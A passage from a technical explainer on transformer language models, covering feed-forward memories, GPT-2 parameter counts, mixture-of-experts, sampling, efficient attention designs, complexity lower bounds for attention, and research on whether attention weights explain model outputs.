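Later work complicates the reading of keys as text patterns. *MemoryLLM* (2026) points out that a key in a middle layer matches against a stream that earlier layers have already changed, so there is no simple way to map it back to the input text. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity into simpler patterns. On a test of how well individual units reveal properties of a text, such as its sentiment, neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.876 and the autoencoder scored 0.879. But a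 transformer with random weights scored 0.837, so a high score on this test is weak evidence that a unit stores something learned.

Other researchers went further than Geva and colleagues and proposed that a handful of neurons can store a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call this "at best, an oversimplification". They used the same method to look for grammar in BERT and found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". They also tested a method that edits facts by changing feed-forward weights. An edit that makes a model complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" should also make it complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada", but the edits did not carry over reliably to reversed statements or to synonyms.

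Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store patterns of token use rather than knowledge. This counts more against the claim that these layers store facts than against the original experiments, which concerned patterns in text and the tokens that follow them.

### Counting the parameters of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small uses vectors of 768 entries, a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and at most 1,024 positions. The twelve heads in each layer have 64 entries each, 768 in total, so the query, key, value and output matrices for all twelve together are each 768 by 768.

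| Part | Calculation, including biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Attention, one layer | 4 × 768 × 768 + 4 × 768 | 2,362,368 |
| Feed-forward, one layer | 2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768 | 4,722,432 |
| Normalisation, one layer | 2 × 2 × 768 | 3,072 |
| All twelve layers | 12 × 7,087,872 | 85,054,464 |
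| Final normalisation | 2 × 768 | 1,536 |
| **Total** | embeddings + positions + layers + final normalisation | **124,439,808** |

The feed-forward part of each layer has about twice as many parameters as the attention part. For vectors of length *d*, attention has four matrices with $d^2$ entries each, for a total of $4d^2$. The feed-forward part has two matrices with $4d^2$ entries each, for a total of $8d^2$. Geva and colleagues state that feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, which follows from this ratio but excludes the embeddings. With embeddings included, the feed-forward share in GPT-2 small is 46%.

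GPT-2 reuses its table of token embeddings as the output matrix, so the total doesn't include a separate one. A separate matrix would bring the total to about 163 million parameters.

### Mixture-of-experts layers

In GPT-2, every token uses every feed-forward parameter. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a router that scores the experts for each token. Only a few high-scoring experts run, and the layer combines their outputs. A model can then have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token, although the computer must still store all of them.

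*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion for each token. Newer models use a smaller fraction. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that its model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion, or 3.7%, for each token, choosing 16 of 896 experts each time.

Developers do not normally assign subjects to the experts, despite the name. Gradient descent sets the experts' weights and usually the router's. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed rule instead chooses the experts from the token's index number alone.

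*Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and Kudugunta, 2026) describes mixture-of-experts designs as standard in large language models. In its more than 2,000 training runs, adding experts kept improving performance even when the number of parameters used per token stayed the same. The design's exact share of models is harder to find, because many companies do not publish their models' architectures. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) covers ten main releases from January and February 2026. At least seven of them also appear in Raschka's list of mixture-of-experts models, *Percent Active Parameters per Token*. Small models are more often dense, meaning every token uses all the parameters.

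### From the stream to scores for every token

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row with the normalised stream. Softmax turns the 50,257 scores into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which multiplies the current token's embedding directly by the output matrix. It can use only that token to predict the next one, but it can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In a full transformer, this direct path remains part of the sum, and the layers add to it.

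### The logit lens

The stream has the same number of dimensions after every layer, so researchers can apply the final normalisation and output matrix after any layer. This technique, the logit lens, gives a next-token distribution for each layer. The distribution after layer six of GPT-2 small is what the model would produce if layers seven to twelve added nothing.

Geva and colleagues did much the same with their 16-layer model. For about a third of the texts, the top token in the bottom few layers matched the model's final prediction, and the share rose quickly from layer ten onwards. When a feed-forward layer changed the top token, the new one usually ranked first only in the sum of the layer's input and output, not in either alone. Of 100 changes at the last layer, 66 were to a word with a distant meaning, such as from "people" to "same", and 34 were to a related word, such as from "later"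 to "earlier".

The method assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing in an early layer as at the end. Geva and colleagues called that assumption naive, and the poor match between keys and values in the lower layers of their model may mean that it fails there. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that decoding is straightforward when the model normalises only the inputs to each part. In a model that normalises after each addition, later steps also rescale what earlier layers wrote, so skipping those steps omits the rescaling as well as their additions. A strange token at an early layer may therefore mean only that the output matrix is unsuitable for decoding that layer.

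### Temperature and top-p

The program that runs the model still has to choose one token from the distribution. It can first divide every score by a number *T*, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Suppose the text is "The soup is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "hot", "cold" and "purple", with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1, top-p 0.9 |
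|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 | 0.731 |
| cold | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 | 0.269 |
| purple | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 | 0 |

A low temperature widens the gaps between scores, making the most likely token even more likely. A high temperature narrows the gaps. The order never changes, so "hot" stays the most likely token at any temperature. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Transformer Explainer* that temperature, often described as a "creativity" control, only changes the probabilities and therefore the randomness of the choice.

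Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens. The program starts with the most probable token and keeps adding the next most probable until their probabilities sum to at least *p*. At *T* = 1, "hot" and "cold" together reach 0.910, so with *p* = 0.9 the program drops "purple" and rescales the other two to sum to 1. At *T* = 2 they reach only 0.813, so "purple" stays. A related method, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens however the probability is spread.

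### The loop, and where chance comes in

The program keeps adding tokens in this way until it draws a special end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. If it draws "purple", the input to the next run is "The soup is purple", exactly as if a user had typed it. The network receives no record that "purple" had a probability of only 0.090 or that "hot" was more likely.

The network's part of this loop is deterministic. With the same weights and text, the equations always give the same scores, and the same temperature and top-p settings then give the same probabilities. The only random step is drawing a token, so a program that always takes the highest-scoring token, or reuses the same random numbers, should produce the same text every time.

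Real systems do not always produce the same text from the same prompt. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how many requests a server is handling at once. A tiny difference can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and the texts can then diverge because every later run starts from a different input. To avoid this, DeepSeek wrote routines for V4 that make the same computation give identical results down to the last bit.

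## How current models make attention cheaper

In a text of *n* tokens, a head with a causal mask compares the first position's query with one key, the second's with two, and so on up to *n* keys for the last. This makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 comparisons in total, which is 500,500 for 1,000 tokens and about 5 billion for 100,000. A text 100 times as long therefore needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons.

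How much this matters depends on how much computation the rest of the model does. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each, and its keys and values have 128 entries each. Each comparison takes 128 multiplications for the score and another 128 to weight the value. For 1,000 tokens, the heads together do about 0.5% as many multiplications as the steps that use the model's 405 billion parameters. For 100,000 tokens, they do about 50% as many, because the work with the parameters grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

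### The key-value cache

A model generating text can reuse the keys and values it computed for earlier tokens. The causal mask keeps earlier positions from drawing on later ones, so their keys and values stay the same when a token is added. The program stores them in a key-value cache and computes a query, key and value only for the newest position. Adding one token to a 100,000-token text then takes about 100,000 comparisons per head instead of 5 billion.

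The cache takes up a lot of memory. Each of the 126 layers in Llama 3.1 405B stores eight keys and eight values per token, and each key or value has 128 numbers, so a token adds 2 × 8 × 128 × 126 = 258,048 numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, that is about half a megabyte per token, or 51.6 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens of a single user's text. The processor also has to read the whole cache to produce each new token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic.

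### FlashAttention: the same sums in another order

A simple program computes the full table of scores, writes it to memory, reads it back for softmax, and then reads the result to average the values. For 100,000 tokens, one head's table has 10 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes. FlashAttention, introduced in 2022, avoids storing this table by loading one block of keys and values at a time into the processor's small, fast memory and keeping only running totals.

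In the three-token example from earlier, the exponentials of the scores were 4.11, 1.00 and 16.92, and the values were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). After the first two tokens, the weighted sum is (4.11, 1.00) and the sum of the exponentials is 5.11. The third token raises them to (21.03, 17.92) and 22.03. Dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the exponentials gives (0.955, 0.813), as before. Real programs also subtract the largest score so far from each score to keep the exponentials from overflowing, and rescale both sums when a larger score appears.

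FlashAttention gives the same result as standard attention, apart from rounding, and makes the same number of comparisons. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) therefore classes it as exact evaluation that saves memory but still takes quadratic time.

### Sharing and compressing keys and values

Llama uses grouped-query attention to store only eight keys and eight values per token in a layer with 128 heads. Each group of 16 heads shares one key and one value per token. Each head still has its own query, so heads in the same group can weight tokens differently, even though they use the same keys and average the same values. Without sharing, the cache of keys and values for 100,000 tokens would take about 826 gigabytes.

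DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which the company introduced in 2024, stores one short vector per position and derives every head's key and value from it:

$$c_j = W^C x_j \qquad k_j = W^{K} c_j \qquad v_j = W^{V} c_j$$

$W^C$ is the same for all heads, while each head has its own $W^K$ and $W^V$. In DeepSeek-V3, $c_j$ has 512 entries, whereas separate keys and values for the 128 heads would have 32,768. The program does not even have to rebuild the keys, because

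$$q_i \cdot (W^{K} c_j) = \big((W^{K})^T q_i\big) \cdot c_j$$

The model can transform the query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors $c_j$. Rotary position encoding would prevent this, because the rotation between a query and a key depends on their distance, so no single transformed query would work for every $c_j$. DeepSeek therefore stores a separate rotated key of 64 entries, which all heads share, and leaves the other key entries unrotated.

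Both methods shrink the cache but leave the number of comparisons as it was.

### Sparse attention

A sparse head compares each query with only some of the earlier keys. The simplest method is to use only the keys in a window of recent tokens, as most layers of Gemma 4 do. Information from further back can still arrive through the layers that attend to the whole text, or by moving from window to window over several layers.

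DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) selects which tokens to attend to by their content. A small added component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main heads attend only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. Training adjusts the indexer so that its scores approximate the attention weights of the full computation. For 100,000 tokens, each main head does about 203 million comparisons instead of 5 billion, roughly 25 times fewer.

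The indexer uses fewer heads and less precise numbers, but it still scores every pair of tokens, so the total work remains quadratic. The cache does not shrink either, because a later query may select any token. A token that the indexer does not select has a weight of exactly zero in that layer. DeepSeek reported benchmark results close to those of the full-attention version, slightly better on some tests and slightly worse on others.

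### Linear attention and a state of fixed size

Linear attention removes softmax. If a head weights each value by the plain dot product, it can regroup the sum:

$$\sum_j (q_i \cdot k_j)\, v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^T\Big) q_i$$

Here $v_j k_j^T$ is a matrix whose entry in row *a* and column *b* is the *a*-th entry of the value times the *b*-th entry of the key. The head only has to keep the sum of these matrices, called its state, and can discard each token's key and value once it has added their matrix to the sum. The state stays the same size, and every new token takes the same amount of work.

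The drawback is interference. Suppose a token with key (1, 0) and value (3, 1) comes first, and a later token has the same key and the value (0, 2). The query (1, 0) now returns (3, 3), which is neither token's value. Gated DeltaNet, a newer design, corrects the state before adding to it. Steifer (2026), in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, gives the update as

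$$S_i = \alpha_i\big(S_{i-1} - \beta_i (S_{i-1} k_i)\, k_i^T\big) + \beta_i v_i k_i^T \qquad u_i = S_i q_i$$

The head first scales keys and queries to length 1. For the new key, the old state returns $S_{i-1}k_i$, and $\beta_i$ sets how much of that to replace with the new value. The gate $\alpha_i$, which is not an attention weight, sets how much of the old state to keep. The head computes $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$, both between 0 and 1, from the current token's vector. When both are 1, the query (1, 0) in the example returns (0, 2), the latest value. If $\beta_i$ is instead ½ for the second token, the query returns (1.5, 1.5).

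This brings back the recurrent network and its fixed-size bottleneck, which attention removed from translation in 2014. In Steifer's test case, a model reads a string of *n* bits and then a position *j*, and must combine the bit at *j* with the string's parity (whether the number of ones is odd). A DeltaNet head can track parity as it reads, but *j* comes only at the end, so by then the head's state must hold essentially the entire string. Steifer proved that a model made only of such layers fails if its state has fewer than *n* − 1 bits, however many intermediate tokens it writes. Attention can look up the bit but is poor at parity, and at fixed numerical precision an attention-only model needs a number of intermediate tokens that grows as a power of the text's length. A model that combines one DeltaNet layer with two attention layers can do the task without any intermediate tokens.

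Many models therefore mix the two. Qwen3-Next, Steifer's motivating example, has 48 layers in a repeating pattern of three DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Its 36 DeltaNet layers hold a fixed total of 18.9 million numbers. If they were attention layers like the other twelve, they would store that many numbers for 512 tokens and about 195 times as many for 100,000 tokens. At 16 bits per number, the fixed state holds some 300 million bits, so Steifer's theorem would not limit the model at ordinary lengths even without the attention layers. The shape of the state sets a tighter limit. Each of Qwen3-Next's states is a matrix with 128 columns, so it can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 different keys.

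Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) uses the same three-to-one pattern, with a separate gate for each entry of the key. Its cache is reportedly up to 75% smaller because only a quarter of its layers have a cache that grows. Moonshot also reported that it generates text up to six times faster at a million tokens and scores better than a comparable model with full attention in every layer.

### What open models use

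| Model | Numbers stored per token and layer | Layers with a growing cache | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, without sharing | 32,768 | 126 | 826 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B, as built | 2,048 | 126 | 51.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 576 | 61 | 7.0 GB |
| Qwen3-Next | 1,024 | 12 | 2.5 GB |

All the figures assume two bytes per number. Qwen3-Next's fixed state adds about 0.04 GB. The models differ in size as well as design, so only the first two rows isolate the effect of one method.

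By 2026, developers were freely combining these methods. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) cites MiniMax M3, released in June with sparse attention and a context of a million tokens. It also cites Nemotron-H, which mixes attention with Mamba, another design with a fixed-size state, and MiniCPM-SALA, which mixes sparse and linear attention. *HySparse2* (2026) presents a sparse design whose layers share caches. To build the cache for a prompt, the program runs only half of the model, including a single layer of full attention. The design also retrieves information from long texts better than both its predecessor and a hybrid with windowed layers.

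The companies behind the leading closed models mostly do not disclose their architectures, so outsiders cannot say which of these methods those models use.

### Does attention have to take quadratic time?

Alman and Song gave the standard result on when attention can be approximated in subquadratic time in 2023. They considered queries, keys and values whose dimension grows in proportion to log *n*. *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (2026) states their theorem that no subquadratic-time algorithm can approximate attention to within 1/poly(*n*), an error that shrinks like a power of *n*, if the entries are about as large as $\sqrt{\log n}$. If the entries grow more slowly, an almost linear-time algorithm exists. *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions* (2025) reports that later work extended the hardness result to the gradients used in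 training and to attention with rotary encoding.

The negative half depended on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns *k*-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *N* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each an "or" of at most *k* variables or their negations. Trying every combination takes about $2^N$ steps. According to SETH, no fixed reduction of the exponent, such as from $N$ to $0.99N$, is possible for every *k*.

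The link to attention is the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether any two of *n* vectors of zeros and ones have a dot product of zero. The reduction from *k*-SAT splits the variables into two halves and creates a vector for each way of setting each half. The vector has a 0 for every condition the setting satisfies and a 1 for every other condition. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives an example with three conditions ($x_1$ or $y_1$; not $x_1$ or $y_2$; $x_2$ or not $y_1$). Setting $x_1$ false and $x_2$ true gives (1, 0, 0), and setting $y_1$ true and $y_2$ false gives (0, 1, 1). Their dot product is zero, so the two settings together satisfy all three conditions. With $N$ variables, each half has $2^{N/2}$ vectors, so an algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in $n^{1.9}$ steps would solve *k*-SAT in about $2^{0.95N}$ steps.

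Huang and Chen's paper gives a short reduction from the orthogonal vectors problem to attention. It uses one set of vectors, with their signs reversed, as both keys and values, and the other set, multiplied by a number *β*, as queries. Before that multiplication, an orthogonal pair scores 0 and every other pair scores a negative whole number. The dot product of the head's output with the original query is a weighted average of these scores, and with *n* keys it is within (ln *n*)/*β* of the highest one. For 1,000 keys and *β* = 28, the gap is at most 0.25, so rounding recovers the highest score exactly. A fast algorithm for attention would therefore find orthogonal vectors fast. The argument needs a large *β*, which is consistent with the role of large entries in Alman and Song's theorem.

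In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH with algorithms that solve *k*-SAT, for every fixed *k*, in far fewer than $2^{cN}$ steps for any constant *c* > 0. A month earlier, *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* (2026) had noted that essentially all previous lower bounds for attention assumed SETH. The refutation removed the support for those bounds but did not show that they are wrong. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the failure of the hypothesis does not make its implications false. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would have given a fast one for *k*-SAT, but the reduction does not work in the other direction.

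The obvious replacement is to assume directly that orthogonal vectors takes nearly quadratic time. Huang and Chen show that, under this assumption, attention also takes nearly quadratic time as long as the length of the vectors grows with *n*, however slowly. They also show that Alman and Song's bound still holds. Chukhin reports in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) that the assumption is still open and that the new *k*-SAT algorithms are not known to give a much faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors. Chukhin also proved, without any assumption, that circuits with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" gates need close to $n^2$ gates to solve the problem. This is modest support for the assumption, because general computers are much less restricted than such circuits.

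*Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* proposes a new assumption that would restore a quadratic barrier, but for vectors somewhat longer than those in Alman and Song's theorem. Few people have yet had time to try to disprove the assumption, and recent results are another reason not to rely on it too heavily. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two other long-trusted hypotheses that same October, although its method did not speed up orthogonal vectors. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) then removed a separate argument for the hardness of orthogonal vectors of moderate length.

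No one has found a fast general algorithm either. Huang and Chen's algorithm, for vectors of fixed length *d*, has a running time that grows roughly as $n^{2-2/(\lfloor d/2 \rfloor+1)}$, which is almost linear for *d* = 2 or 3. For *d* = 64, the key length in GPT-2, the exponent is 1.94. At 100,000 tokens, that would about halve the running time compared with quadratic growth, before counting the factors that the formula leaves out.

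The lower bounds are also for the hardest possible inputs and a very small error, so they do not rule out methods like DeepSeek's indexer, which only has to work well enough on the texts a trained model processes.

### What changes in the textbook account

FlashAttention doesn't change the equations for an attention head. In grouped-query and latent attention, each head still takes a softmax-weighted average of values, but its keys and values are not fully separate from those of other heads. Sparse attention also takes this average, but over fewer tokens. Models that use it no longer compare each token with all earlier ones in every layer.

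A DeltaNet layer differs even more from standard attention. It has queries, keys and values, but no set of positive weights that sum to 1. Researchers can calculate how much an earlier token contributes to the output by expanding the state, but the contribution may be negative, and it changes as later tokens overwrite what the earlier one stored. Three in four layers of Qwen3-Next work this way, so researchers can plot attention weights only for the remaining quarter.

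## Whether attention weights explain an output

Suppose a model calls a film review negative, and one of its attention heads puts 0.8 of its weight on the word "waste". Someone looking at a plot of the attention weights might conclude that "waste" is the reason for the answer. If so, deleting "waste" should affect the answer more than deleting other words, and moving the weight to a different word should change the answer.

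### The 2019 exchange

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested both predictions. Their main models were small recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, followed by a single attention step that averaged the hidden states. The tasks included judging film reviews, detecting diabetes in hospital discharge notes, answering questions about news articles and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

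They first ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One ranked words by how much the output changed when they deleted each word, and the other used the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Across tasks and classes, average agreement with attention ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 for deletion. The gradient and deletion rankings generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

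Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the altered ones emphasised "was", but the model gave a score of 0.01 both times. In the diabetes task, however, changing the weights usually changed the prediction when the notes did indicate diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

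Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the ranking results convincing but objected to the altered weights. Training adjusts the part of the model that computes attention weights along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead chose new weights separately for each text, and had not shown that any trained model would produce them. For an average film review in the data, which has 179 tokens, their search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

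"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests. In the first, models were trained with attention weights that were always uniform. This barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) on two news tasks, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of them, so those tasks are of little use for testing whether attention explains an output. On the task of detecting diabetes from medical notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. In the second test, the same model was retrained from eight random starting points to measure how much the weights vary between training runs. They varied a lot for notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights less remarkable for those notes.

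For the third test, they gave the learned weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. For the fourth, they trained a complete "adversary" model to match the original model's predictions while using different weights, then gave the adversary's weights to the simpler network too.

| Weights given to the simpler network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
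|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights carry information about which words matter. But on film reviews, an adversarial model matched the original's F1 score with substantially different weights, although the difference was smaller than Jain and Wallace had achieved by changing the weights separately for each text. A model can therefore reach the same answers with more than one set of attention weights.

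Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention weights explain an output depends on what "explanation" means. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, and a faithful one describes what actually led the model to its output. Alternative attention weights do not undermine a plausible explanation, but Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that they should concern anyone who wants a single faithful one. Finding out what a network computes requires a faithful explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019) tested text classifiers in *Is Attention Interpretable?* and reached a similar middle position, that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide to it.

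### Large weights on small values

A transformer has many heads in many layers, which adds further reasons for caution. The simplest is the one mentioned earlier, that a large weight on a value close to zero adds little. Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and the transformed value of each is $W^O W^V x_j$, which the head multiplies by the weight:

| Token | Weight | Transformed value | Contribution | Length of contribution |
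|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | (0.1, 0) | (0.08, 0) | 0.08 |
| B | 0.15 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.60) | 0.60 |
| C | 0.05 | (2, 0) | (0.10, 0) | 0.10 |

The output is (0.18, 0.60). Token A has 80% of the weight and makes the smallest contribution.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each contribution instead of the weight alone. In BERT, heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. The contributions from that token were small, because its transformed values tended to be shortest where its weights were largest. BERT also gave frequent words shorter values, while its weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. Length is a better measure than weight, but it can also mislead, because two long contributions in opposite directions can cancel out.

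A token that contributes little to the output can still affect it. If we mask token A before softmax, the weights of B and C rise to 0.75 and 0.25, and the output becomes (0.5, 3), nearly five times as long as before. Token A supplied almost no information, but its share of the attention kept the weights of B and C low.

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared ways of finding attention heads that contribute little in 14 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On each run they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero and checked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average they could remove more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Looking for heads with unusually small output vectors worked best. Looking only for a large attention weight on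 the first token missed some of the removable heads, amounting to more than 7% of all heads.

### Mixed positions and parallel routes

A weight also applies to a position, which can hold information about words other than the one that stands there. In "not good", a head in the first layer can add information about "not" to the stream at "good". If a head in the second layer then puts 0.8 of its weight on that position, it may be retrieving the negation. Jain and Wallace suspected the same problem in their recurrent networks, where each hidden state can depend on every word. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple network that handled each word separately, average agreement between attention and the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

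In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) studied articles, prepositions and punctuation, which may gather information from the words around them. They added a constant to the attention score of every such token in every head, which raised the attention these tokens received by 16–24%. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and may have worsened in a 3-billion-parameter one. They concluded that these tokens matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions back but measured behaviour at 40 to 90, and they ran the Llama tests with only two random seeds.

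Information can also bypass the plotted head through other heads and the feed-forward layers. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) gives an example from Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity. Some of the model's heads had weights that matched known regulatory links between genes, but replacing the weights of the ten best-matching heads with uniform ones had no effect on how well the model predicted the results of disturbing a gene.

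Averaging attention weights over all the heads doesn't solve the problem. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where a model obeyed or broke an instruction not to use a certain word. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases, and the weight on the forbidden word was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not.

Treating the heads separately works better. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, asked which parts of a prompt influence a language model's answer, and defined influence as the drop in the answer's probability when they removed that part. In one example, a model had to find a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report. One head in layer 19 put large weights on the three field-goal distances, while heads in layers 6 and 25 favoured seemingly unrelated text. Their method gives a passage *s* the score

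$$\tau_s = \sum_h \theta_h\, a_{h,s}$$

where $a_{h,s}$ is the attention that head *h* gives to the passage while the model writes the answer, and $\theta_h$ says how far to trust that head. The researchers removed random parts of many training prompts and chose the coefficients that best predicted the effects. On new prompts, the scores were about as reliable as those from methods that remove parts of each prompt afresh, at a fraction of the cost. So the weights of large language models do contain usable evidence about influence, but it took removal experiments to learn which heads to believe.

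### Attention sinks

In many models, the most conspicuous feature of an attention map is a large weight on the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens attention sinks. They found these sinks while trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent keys and values. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 instead lowered perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

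Xiao and colleagues traced this to softmax, which forces a head to put its weight somewhere even when no token is useful. Dropping the first token removes a large part of the sum that softmax divides by, so the other weights jump, as they did for B and C when we masked token A. The first token is a suitable place for the unneeded weight because every later position can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, attention never mixes other tokens into its vector. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) adds that the first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens, so a large weight on it adds little to the head's output.

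In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information heads mix between positions. If every head mixed information strongly in every layer, the vectors at different positions would become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to a sink leaves the residual stream nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 7B head that looks for apostrophes, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

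If this account is right, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should need more sinks. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model put at least 0.8 of their weight on the first token on average, compared with 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. Barbero and colleagues also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths. Those trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts had many, even though all reached similar losses.

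A third test measured mixing more directly. The team changed one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker. This result is harder to interpret, because removing a token that a model depends on can disrupt it in other ways. In one of the team's own small models, trained with the marker always first, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

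### Gated attention

If heads use sinks to switch themselves off, a model with a separate off switch should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one. If $r_i$ is a head's weighted average of values at position *i*, the gated version is

$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i \odot \sigma(W^G x_i)$$

where $W^G$ is a trained matrix, σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The output matrix then applies to $\tilde{r}_i$. When the gate is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, wherever its attention weights are.

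In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the average weight on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76. Three variants reduced that weight less. A gate that could go no lower than 0.5 left the first token with 45% of the weight, and one that ignored the input left it with 36%. A gate applied to the values before averaging, which therefore could not depend on the attending position, left it with 30%. One would expect these results if sinks exist mainly to let a head contribute at some positions and not at others.

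The result counts against Barbero and colleagues' stronger suggestion that sinks are necessary for learning to handle long texts, but it fits their main idea well, because a gate also limits mixing. After both versions of a smaller model had their context extended to 128,000 tokens, the gated one scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ordinary one 31.7. Sinks did little harm at the lengths used in training. Before the extension, the gated version scored 79.8 at 32,000 tokens and the ordinary one 79.5.

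Gating makes attention maps less cluttered, but it adds another factor that the maps don't show. An attention weight of 0.8 on "waste" has little effect on the output if the gate then multiplies the result by 0.02.

### What a map of weights can support

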